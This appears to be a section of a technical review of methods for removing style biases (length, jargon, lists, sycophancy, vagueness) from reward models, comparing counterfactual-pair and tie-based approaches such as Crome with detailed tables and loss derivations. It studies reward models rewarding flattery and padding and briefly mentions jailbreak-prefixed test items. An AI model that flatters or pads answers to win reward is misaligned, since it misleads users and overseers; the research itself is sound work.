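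If the labeller had found $B$'s single cause more useful but chosen $A$ only because it looked thorough, the same flips would have given correct labels. The flips can't distinguish these cases because they show why the reference model preferred $A$, not why the labeller did. Cases where the flips give wrong labels are probably common enough to matter. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that two earlier length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer response.

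An unfaithful rewrite causes a different error. If $A'$ left out two of the causes in $A$, $B$ might really be better than $A'$, and the label would be correct for that pair. But Kim and colleagues treat $A'$ as equal in content to $A$ and infer that $B$ is also better than $A$, which doesn't follow.

The flipped pairs also do little to remove the length bonus. Both responses have about the same length, so a per-token bonus nearly cancels when the loss takes the difference between their scores. Such pairs train the reward model to compare responses of similar length, but hardly penalise it for using length when the responses differ in length.

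### Near-chance reward models and a better policy

Kim and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They retrained all its weights on the new triplets, and in a separate run used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They also used the triplets to train a reward model starting from the base language model, and reimplemented ODIN for comparison. The first column below shows accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the answer that was shorter by at least two length bins.

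| Reward model | Shorter answer won | RewardBench | RewardBench, Chat only | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 24.9% | 48.6% | 71.8% | 29.3% |
| Low-rank fine-tune | 24.8% | 49.7% | 73.2% | 28.8% |
| Full fine-tune | 49.3% | 50.6% | 49.1% | 27.6% |
| Trained from the base model | 50.8% | 48.6% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 49.9% | 21.9% |

(For the untreated model on RewardBench 2, the paper prints an average of 25.0%, but its five category scores average 29.3%. With that correction, the untreated model has the highest average in the column.)

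The main result is the rise in accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% in the first column, which covers pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. The untreated model picked the longer answer in about three-quarters of these pairs, and the fully fine-tuned model picks it in about half. But guessing would score 50%, and the fine-tuned model is also within three points of 50% in every category of RewardBench. Its Chat accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. These results are consistent with a reward model that has lost its length bias and has little else to judge by. Accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer would help show whether it learned to judge content. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's factuality questions rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, where guessing yields 25%, which is a clear sign that it learned something.

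Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance. The averages support this only because the untreated model was already at chance, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a better reward model would lose. The model's size doesn't fully explain its chance-level score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built an ordinary reward model with 4 billion parameters on a newer base model for *DynaCF*, and it scored 83.2% on RewardBench.

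The low-rank fine-tune changed almost nothing, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the limits of partial fine-tuning. The full fine-tune ended up close to the model trained from the base language model, so it may have worked largely by overwriting what the untreated model had learned.

The policy results are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained policies with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, averaging three runs.

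| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| PPO, untreated reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| PPO, fully fine-tuned reward model | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |
| PPO, ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |

The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled while the responses became 45% shorter. The paper's appendix swaps this row with that of the reward model trained from the base model, at 36.06%, which makes no practical difference. The raw win rate rose by only four percentage points. That gain is probably real, since even the worst of the six runs with the two retrained reward models won more comparisons (29.3%) than the best run with the untreated one (29.1%). Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 1.97% to 6.25%. The raw win rate rose from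 3.36% to 4.45%, which is about nine more wins in 805 prompts.

Surprisingly, a reward model that scored near chance on benchmarks still improved the policy. Pure noise would have left the policy close to its starting length, so the reward model must have favoured shorter responses or something that goes with them. That would fit the training data, in which the relabelled pairs promote the content of the originally shorter response. Much of the improvement may therefore come from cutting the starting policy's abundant padding. ODIN's responses were short but unsuccessful, which suggests that brevity alone isn't enough, but Kim and colleagues trained that policy with different software and settings.

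### Keeping the human label

Rewrites can help decide how much each original preference pair should count in training, without supplying new labels. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues edit the chosen response with fixed rules instead of a language model, check that the edits stay close to the original, and measure how far the score gap moves and how often the preference reverses. Pairs that are more sensitive to the edits get less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss, down to a minimum of 0.1. If the method misjudges a good pair, that pair counts for less in training, but its label stays the same.

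With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%, and Hard accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%. Recomputing the sensitivities throughout training gave the best result, because a reward model relies on style for different pairs as it learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, worse than with no correction. Kim and colleagues also ran their flip test only once, with a fixed reference model, so the flips may be weak evidence of the biases of the model they then trained.

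He and colleagues train on rewrites in a way that preserves the human verdict. They leave the chosen response unchanged, add a suspect feature such as padding to the rejected one, and keep the pair only if a check finds that the chosen response is still better. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they also fine-tune a reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data as a control. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such features, one 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 70.2% at first, 76.2% after the ordinary data and 78.7% after the rewritten pairs. Further training on ordinary pairs would thus account for about 6 of the 8.5 points gained.

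## Counterfactual pairs for several style features, checked against human judgement

He and colleagues added suspect features to rejected responses without measuring how readers felt about those features. Readers' views matter because a reward model should penalise a feature such as jargon only as much as it makes answers worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had already used much the same repair and checked it against human judgement. They made counterfactual pairs for five features, asked people to choose between the responses in each pair, and compared these choices with reward models' scores before and after the repair.

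### Five features and 500 pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 queries for each of these features:

- Length: more words for the same points.
- Structure: lists instead of prose.
- Jargon: technical terms where plain words would do.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with the user or praising the question.
- Vagueness: many broad statements instead of a few specific ones.

The queries for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so the queries for it were generated to express one, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness queries were about research on language technology, where a broad, shallow answer is clearly flawed.

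GPT-4o answered each query and then made each pair using Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was testing, so their verdicts were somewhat less independent.

The rewrites sometimes changed more than the intended feature. In one example, the longer version of an answer about exercise adds new information by recommending 30 minutes a day and mentioning cortisol. In another, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific one is prose, so a reward model biased towards lists might score the vague answer higher for that reason. Human judgements help here because people compared the same pairs, including the unintended changes.

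### Skew and miscalibration

For query $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the response without the feature and $y_i'$ the response with it. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores $y_i'$ higher and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred $y_i'$ and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i,\qquad \text{Human skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i,\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-h_i|.$$

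Skew is how often the model prefers the response with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Suppose there are ten pairs about jargon, and people prefer the jargon version only in pairs 1 and 2, so the human skew is 20%. Three invented reward models compare with these human preferences as follows.

| Reward model | Prefers jargon in pairs | Skew | Gap to human skew | Miscalibration |
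|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 50% | 30 points | 50% |
| B | 9, 10 | 20% | 0 points | 40% |
| C | None | 0% | 20 points | 20% |

Model B matches the human rate but prefers jargon in the wrong pairs. Model C has the lowest miscalibration because it rejects jargon every time, even in the two pairs where people liked it. A developer therefore needs both measures.

It also helps to know what miscalibration to expect from a model whose verdicts on individual pairs are unrelated to people's. With skew $m$ and human skew $h$, it is

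$$m(1-h)+h(1-m)=h+m(1-2h).$$

Choosing the feature less often can lower a model's miscalibration when people choose it less than half the time, even if the model gets no better at identifying which answers the feature suits. It raises miscalibration when people choose the feature more than half the time.

### What the reward models preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

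The size of the problem varied by feature. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the jargon version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, about the same rate as people. They preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about 50% of the time. Three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

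The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. The middle column below is derived from their counts of how often each feature appeared in only one of the two responses.

| Feature | Training pairs won by the response with the feature, where the two differed | Reward models' skew on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% |
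| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% |
| Length | 46.4% | 60.1% |
| Vagueness | 4.4% | About 61% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. That fits the results for structure well, but it doesn't explain those for length or vagueness, because the longer or vaguer response was usually the rejected one in the training data. Perhaps the vague responses in training had little content, while those in the test were broad surveys that looked thorough. Some vague answers were also formatted as lists, which may have helped them. Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward models learn from a limited number of easy pairs may apply to length.

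### The repair

To build the new training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled the Skywork responses for each feature and selected pairs where neither response had it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the pair kept its original label. The label is usually still correct, because the chosen response had already been preferred to the rejected one before the rewrite. It could be wrong if the two were close in quality and the rewrite improved the rejected one, for example by adding information along with length. Unlike He and colleagues, they describe no check for this.

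Each feature had 500 to 1,000 new pairs. For structure and jargon, the researchers also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the fine-tuning data reasonably close to normal conversations. The feature appeared in these examples about as often as in the training data. They used low-rank fine-tuning on each reward model, separately for each feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap to human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

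| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Only the improvements in miscalibration for jargon and vagueness are clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because they were calculated as if the results before and after fine-tuning came from separate samples, although the pairs were the same.

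The models probably didn't become much better at judging individual answers. By the formula above, lowering the jargon skew by 25.8 points would reduce miscalibration by 15.0 points even if the models' verdicts were unrelated to people's, and the actual reduction was 17.0. For length, the formula gives 5.0 points and the actual reduction was 3.4. Most of the improvement on these two features could therefore come from the models choosing the answer with more jargon or greater length less often overall.

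Still, about 1,000 pairs had a large effect on skew, whereas Kim and colleagues' low-rank fine-tuning on 412,286 pairs changed almost nothing. The design of the pairs may be part of the reason. In the smaller set, only the rejected response has the feature, so any bonus the reward model gives the feature raises the loss. In Kim and colleagues' relabelled pairs, the two responses had similar lengths.

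Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each.

| Feature | Skew before | Skew after | Human skew | Reduction in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% | 3.6 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | About 23% | 20.9% | 15.1 points |
| Vagueness | About 61% | 38.5% | Not stated | 17.9 points |

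These reductions are close to those from the separate repairs and took fewer pairs per feature, but the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. One model can evidently learn several repairs at once. But the researchers picked these three features because the separate repairs had worked on them, so the test doesn't cover combinations that include structure or sycophancy.

### Why the repair can overshoot

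Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Either rise could be noise, but we would expect both. The reward models already preferred structure about as often as people did, and the repair lowered their rate by 10 points. They already preferred sycophancy less often than people did, and their rate fell further after the repair.

The loss explains why. Suppose a reward model's score is $q+wf$, where $q$ is its judgement of the content, $f$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight on the feature. If the chosen response leads by $\Delta q$ on content and only the rejected one has the feature, the loss is

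$$-\log\sigma(\Delta q-w).$$

Lowering $w$ always reduces this loss, even when $w$ is already negative. The new pairs therefore train the model to penalize the feature, and the penalty keeps growing until training ends or other pairs counteract it. The gradient is largest when the two responses are close in content. At $w=0$, it is 0.5 if $\Delta q=0$ but only 0.05 if $\Delta q=3$.

A tie label would instead teach indifference. If a response and its own rewrite differ only in the feature, labelling them a tie gives the loss

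$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-w),$$

which is lowest at $w=0$. Developers could get the same result without ties by adding the feature to the chosen response in half of the pairs and to the rejected one in the other half. The feature would then no longer predict which response wins.

The method of He et al. carries the same risk. One of the six cues they identified is a precise statement of uncertainty, such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast. If such statements appear only in rejected responses, a reward model may learn to penalise honest statements of uncertainty. Checking that the chosen response is still better makes the label correct but doesn't prevent this.

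In the earlier *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response was wrong but appealing. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but found it hard to get answers of the right difficulty. Instead, they asked language models for answers with specific kinds of error, or had GPT-4 answer a similar but different question. They then removed the pairs that two existing models both judged correctly. Because the rejected responses contain real errors, the labels depend less on style than Bharadwaj and colleagues' do, but the pairs also vary many features at once.

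Adding these pairs to a reward model's training data raised its RewardBench average from 85.8% to 89.8% and its Chat Hard score from 65.1% to 80.7%. On Park and colleagues' test of six biases, accuracy on length items rose from 41.2% to 82.4%. Accuracy on items where the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, but there were only 12 distinct items, so the drop is four answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and recommend using it only alongside other preference data. Skywork's collection includes OffsetBias, so the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had already been trained on such counterexamples and still had large biases.

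Removing a style bonus should lower a reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy pairs, where the correct answer is the more stylish one, because the bonus had been helping the model there. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods consistently lowered Easy accuracy while raising Hard accuracy. A drop in Easy accuracy therefore isn't enough to show overcorrection. A better sign is Easy accuracy falling below Hard accuracy, which would suggest that the model now penalises style. Lamparth and colleagues extend the idea of overcorrection to trained policies, where it means a fall in the true quality of the responses.

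### Zero effect or the human rate

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a reward model's skew should be close to the human rate. The alternative target, that the feature has no effect on the score, requires different labels. If people prefer the version with the feature in a share $h$ of otherwise equal pairs, the weight that best fits their choices is $\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$, as with a length bonus. This weight is about −1.3 for jargon and about +2.1 for structure, which people prefer at a rate of about 90%. Labelling the pairs as ties would set both weights to zero, so the score would reflect neither the apparent advantage of lists nor the apparent drawback of jargon.

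For structure, the human rate seems the better target, because readers can tell whether a list makes an answer easier to use, and in these pairs they usually thought it did. The case for a target of zero is stronger when the feature can mislead the people judging it. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that labellers reward responses that match their beliefs and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. A developer may want a reward model that rewards flattery less than people do, so the rise in miscalibration for sycophancy is weak evidence of harm. In He and colleagues' control runs, further training on ordinary preference pairs lowered accuracy on sycophancy tests by 2 to 5 points for all three reward models, as we would expect if the labels partly reward flattery.

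The human rate is also uncertain. Bharadwaj and colleagues excluded ties and fully split votes, then scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or less if they could also choose a tie. As a group, people clearly leaned against the longer versions, but the majority vote on any one pair is weak evidence, and some of the measured miscalibration is noise that debiasing could not remove.

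Skew is a poor test of the zero-effect target. If a reward model gives both versions the same score, its skew is zero, which looks like complete dislike of the feature. If the scores differ only by tiny random amounts, its skew is about 50%, whether or not people care about the feature. Reber and colleagues estimate the average difference in score, which is more informative.

Even an accurately measured human preference rate is an average over queries, while a list may improve the answer to one question and spoil the answer to another. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the human judgements only for testing. Developers could instead label each counterfactual pair with the version people preferred for that query and train on those labels. The reward model could then learn when a feature helps. Labelling 1,000 pairs with three judges each would require 3,000 judgements.

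## Augmenting along quality attributes when the style features are unknown

Counterfactual pairs for length or jargon correct only the style features that developers thought to test. Srivastava and colleagues developed Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) for when nobody knows which style features a reward model has learned to reward. In Crome, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a given prompt good, such as accuracy or completeness, and then edits answers along one quality at a time. They reason that an answer has only a few relevant qualities but a vast number of stylistic features. Crome also uses RRM's method of labeling two answers as tied when they are shown with the wrong prompt, which is meant to keep the reward model from rewarding style changes that come with the edits.

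### From one preference pair to twenty-one

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, lists the quality attributes and edits the answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer explains how each cause warms the planet. The rejected answer leaves out most of that explanation and refers the user to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

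Gemini reads the prompt and both answers, names five qualities (in this case accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness), and lists what would raise or lower each one. It then writes five versions of the chosen answer, each worse on one quality, and five versions of the rejected answer, each better on one.

| New pairs | Number per original pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer against a version made worse on one quality | 5 | Chosen answer preferred |
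| Rejected answer against a version made better on one quality | 5 | Improved version preferred |
| Two answers to the same prompt, shown with an unrelated question | About 10 | Tie |

In the less accurate version of the chosen answer, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". The more accurate version of the rejected answer adds that they trap heat. One example of a tie pairs a question about serial communication standards with two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy.

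Gemini's rewrite is the losing response when it makes a chosen answer worse and the winning response when it makes a rejected answer better. If similar numbers of both kinds of pair survive filtering, a reward model can't predict the winner from Gemini's prose style alone. This is an advantage over Kim and colleagues' data, where the rewriter's response was usually the rejected one.

A language model then checks that each edit clearly changed the intended quality and nothing else. In the global warming example, it rejected one edit out of ten. It accepted the less clear version, although that version no longer explained how the gases warm the planet, which Gemini had also listed as part of completeness. The label is still correct, but the pair doesn't isolate clarity. Conciseness is riskier, because Gemini listed "omission of essential details" as something that increases it. An edit that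 removed essential details could make an answer worse and still be labeled an improvement.

The last step applies RRM's filter with the same threshold of 0.2. This cuts the data from 21 to about 3.5 times the size of the original set of 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

### The combined loss

Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores in a pair, with the preferred answer first if there is one. The loss is

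$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}}-\log\sigma(\Delta)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the ties is 1 in the experiments. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of $\lambda$. This must be a slip, because the loss would then fall as tied answers moved further apart.)

The tie term is smallest when the scores are equal, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. It is 0.724 for a gap of 0.5 and 1.127 for a gap of 2. Its gradient is $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$, which is 0.12 for the smaller gap and 0.38 for the larger, so training pulls the scores together about three times as strongly at the larger gap. The filter also removes tied pairs whose two responses the ordinary reward model scores within about 0.85 of each other.

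### The theorem and its assumptions

In a preprint of June 2025, Srivastava and colleagues offered a theorem to explain why editing only quality should be enough. Suppose there are $k$ quality attributes, $\ell$ style attributes and $m$ edited pairs. If $\theta$ is the list of true weights in the score and $\hat\theta$ the estimate, the error is at most of the order of

$$\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{1}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right),$$

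where $\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1$ is the total size of the weights left after setting aside the largest few. In the worst case the error grows in proportion to the number of quality attributes. The number of style attributes enters only through a logarithm. With five quality attributes, going from 100 style attributes to 10,000 would raise the square-root term by only 41%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

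- Every attribute is simply present or absent.
- The true score depends only on quality attributes, taken singly or in pairs, and most of the possible terms are zero.
- Each edit flips one quality attribute and leaves the others as they were.
- Style attributes do not change when quality attributes do.
- The learner sees the exact difference in true score, and chooses the smallest set of weights that fits.

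The preprint contradicts the assumption about style. According to its diagram of the editing process, some style features "get dragged along" when quality changes, as when length changes with clarity. This also happens in the global warming edits, where the more accurate version of the rejected answer is longer than the original, and the less concise version of the chosen answer opens with "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!"

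Even if the assumption held, the edited pairs could not remove a length bonus, because the bonus cancels between answers of equal length, as in Kim and colleagues' relabelled pairs. In the theorem, the bonus disappears because the learning rule favours small weights. A reward model trained with the loss above has no such rule, and the original pairs still favour the same style as before. If style changes with quality, the edited pairs can teach a style preference, for example when the improved version is usually longer. In both cases the ties have to remove the style bias, and the theorem doesn't cover ties.

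The bound is also too loose to apply to five attributes. With the constants used in the proof, it sets no weights aside and allows an error of more than four times the total size of the true weights, which is larger than the error from setting every weight to zero. The proof also seems to have a gap. Its claim that the features are nearly uncorrelated rests on the average product of two features being at most about $4/k$. But any one feature changes in only about one edit in $k$, so its average square shrinks at the same rate, and the correlation need not shrink.

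In the ICLR 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues drop the theorem and leave formal guarantees to future work, so the case for the method is empirical. They also change the preprint's description of Crome from "grounded in" a causal model to "inspired by" one.

### How well the ties cancel style

Srivastava and colleagues checked whether the edits had introduced two known biases. Length differences in the edited pairs clustered more tightly around zero than in the original pairs. A language model rated the improved answers about as low for sycophancy as the rejected answers they came from. These results suggest that the edits didn't introduce a bias toward length or sycophancy, but the checks can't cover the unknown features that Crome is meant to handle.

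The ties apply to any feature, because the two answers keep all their differences when the question changes. But they have the same weakness as RRM's ties: a reward model can ignore style in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues describe this outcome themselves when they say that the ties teach a model biased towards bullet points to reward them "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query".

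Crome also names some style features. Format was one of the five qualities in the global warming example, where the user had asked for a table. The paper prints Gemini's lists for ten other prompts, and three of those lists include conciseness. For those three prompts, the edits train the reward model directly against wordiness.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

For every base model tested, the table shows RRM's RewardBench accuracy, then Crome's. The Gemma-2-9B figures are means of three training runs, whose overall averages differed very little.

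| Base model and design | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 82.5 → 87.8 | 71.1 → 72.3 | 74.7 → 87.1 | 87.3 → 94.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 83.5 → 85.5 | 69.2 → 65.8 | 73.1 → 84.1 | 94.4 → 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 82.0 → 83.2 | 64.8 → 61.7 | 75.3 → 82.2 | 90.9 → 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 78.2 → 80.8 | 59.7 → 58.7 | 72.4 → 78.9 | 82.7 → 88.7 |
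| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 66.2 → 70.7 | 43.8 → 50.0 | 47.6 → 55.1 | 79.4 → 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 67.0 → 72.5 | 49.3 → 53.6 | 50.1 → 60.0 | 73.4 → 83.5 |

Crome had the higher average in all six comparisons. Safety and Reasoning account for 92% of the gain in the top row. Chat Hard scores fell in three rows. The wrong answer in Chat Hard is often the more polished one, so the results are weakest in the category closest to style bias.

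The gain in reasoning may be partly specific to RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, Crome scored 63.6% overall, against 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for an ordinary reward model. It beat RRM on factuality (65.3% against 55.8%) and safety (66.7% against 57.3%). But it scored lowest of the three on following precise instructions and on mathematics, where it reached 61.8%, against 66.1% for RRM and 63.9% for the ordinary model.

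The most direct test of style bias used RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was the shorter one. When it was shorter by at least 100 tokens, the ordinary model was right 63.5% of the time, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. Some of this large improvement probably comes from safety, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer. A reward model that has learned to prefer refusals will do better on these pairs however it treats length. No matching test used pairs where the correct answer was longer, so these results don't show whether Crome now penalises length.

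### Accuracy on altered items

On reWordBench's altered versions of RewardBench items, Crome averaged 72.7% and RRM 64.7%. The benchmark was unreleased, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and reproduced 23 of the alterations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these, such as paraphrases, are not strictly guaranteed to preserve meaning.

In the run that Srivastava and colleagues broke down by alteration, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23, with an average gain of 9.1 points, but the gains were very uneven. Four of the alterations put a known jailbreak prompt (text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) in front of a harmful request. Crome gained 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points on three of them, but only 1.8 on the fourth. Those three large gains make up 61% of the total, and the average gain across the other 20 alterations was 4.1 points. Crome also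 gained 24.5 points when the answer formats in mathematics items were swapped, an alteration that is clearly about style. Its largest loss, 31.1 points, was on an alteration that adds the losing program to the winning one, and the winning program to the losing one, as code that never runs. This result seems unstable, because Crome gained 19.8 points on the same alteration with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

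A model can score higher on altered items because it is more accurate in general, so Srivastava and colleagues also measured the percentage drop from RewardBench to reWordBench. The drop was 19.78% for Crome, 21.54% for RRM and 21.75% for the ordinary model. With the Bradley-Terry design, the drops were 18.82%, 20.77% and 19.75%. Crome is more robust by this measure too, but only by one to two points, so most of its lead on reWordBench comes from judging the unaltered items better.

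### Four ways of making ties

Srivastava and colleagues compared ties on irrelevant questions with two kinds of tie that keep the original question. For paraphrase ties, a language model rewords an answer without changing its meaning. For content-aligned ties, the language model compares the two answers in a pair quality by quality, then rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. They also tried a mixture of irrelevant-question and content-aligned ties. The table gives the difference from RRM in percentage points for the pairwise 9-billion-parameter model.

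| Ties added to the edited pairs | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant question and content-aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

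The gains in safety and reasoning are about as large without any ties, so they come from the edited pairs. The main effect of the irrelevant questions is on Chat Hard, where they turn a loss of 7.0 points into a small gain. On reWordBench they score about a point lower than no ties, although its alterations are mostly changes of style. Paraphrase and content-aligned ties score slightly lower than no ties on RewardBench. These results in the table contradict Srivastava and colleagues' statement that every kind of tie beat having none.

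Content-aligned ties did best on reWordBench, as we would expect if the loophole matters. Both answers in such a tie are relevant to the prompt, so the loss still penalizes a model that rewards style only in relevant answers. But these ties depend on a faithful rewrite, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewritten content did not match perfectly and that rewriting also changed some style features. For the final method they chose irrelevant questions, which gave the best RewardBench average. A developer more concerned about style might prefer the mixture, which scores 0.8 points lower on RewardBench but 3.2 points higher on reWordBench.

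### Selecting and training policies

For best-of-N, Gemma-2-9B-it answered all 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the answers that each reward model selected. With 4 candidates per prompt, Crome's selections beat RRM's in 28.0% of comparisons, lost in 14.1% and tied in the rest. With 32 candidates, they won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. The lead grows because there are fewer ties, while Crome's share of the comparisons with a winner stays at about two-thirds. GPT-4 was instructed to concentrate on content and disregard length and formatting in most cases, so the result is more relevant to quality but can't show what ordinary readers would prefer.

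Crome also selected correct answers to school mathematics problems somewhat more often than RRM did. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, 39.4% of harmful prompts got a harmful answer when Crome chose from 32 candidates, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary model. Refusals of harmless prompts were about equally common with all three. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answers more harmful under all three reward models, though the increase was slower with Crome. With only 2 candidates, Crome's share of harmful answers was 32.2%.

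Srivastava and colleagues then trained policies with three rounds of DPO, using each reward model to label four new responses per prompt. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

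Crome gave the best length-controlled win rate, but its raw win rate was slightly below RRM's, and the policy trained with it wrote responses only 4% shorter than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. With RRM, responses were longer than with the ordinary reward model here, whereas in the original RRM experiment they were 29% shorter. The effect of these methods on length evidently depends a good deal on the data and the training procedure.

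### How much comes from Gemini

Every edited pair contains information from Gemini. When Gemini writes a less accurate answer, the label reflects Gemini's assessment of accuracy, much as if Gemini had judged the pair. Crome might therefore improve a reward model mainly by distilling a stronger model into it.

Srivastava and colleagues argue against this by testing the rewriting models as judges. Gemini scored 84.96% on RewardBench when choosing between answers directly, and the reward model trained on its edits scored 87.90%. For Gemma-3-27B, a weaker rewriter, the figures were 82.96% and 85.20%. The reward models therefore don't merely copy their teachers' judgments, but the edits could still transfer the teachers' knowledge. Making an answer wrong on purpose is easier than spotting which of two answers is wrong, so the edits can contain more reliable information than the judgments do. Srivastava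 and colleagues make a similar point about language models failing to use knowledge that a task requires only indirectly. The reward model also learned from 60,000 original preference pairs that Gemini didn't have when judging.

The strength of the rewriter matters. When Gemma-3-27B did the listing and editing, Crome led RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench, about half its lead with Gemini. It led by 3.2 points on reWordBench and beat RRM on 18 of the 23 alterations, but its Chat Hard score fell to 68.8%, below RRM's. The two rewriters choose similar qualities. Two language models compared their lists for 50 prompts and found that about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five qualities overlapped, so the difference probably lies in how well the rewriters edit.

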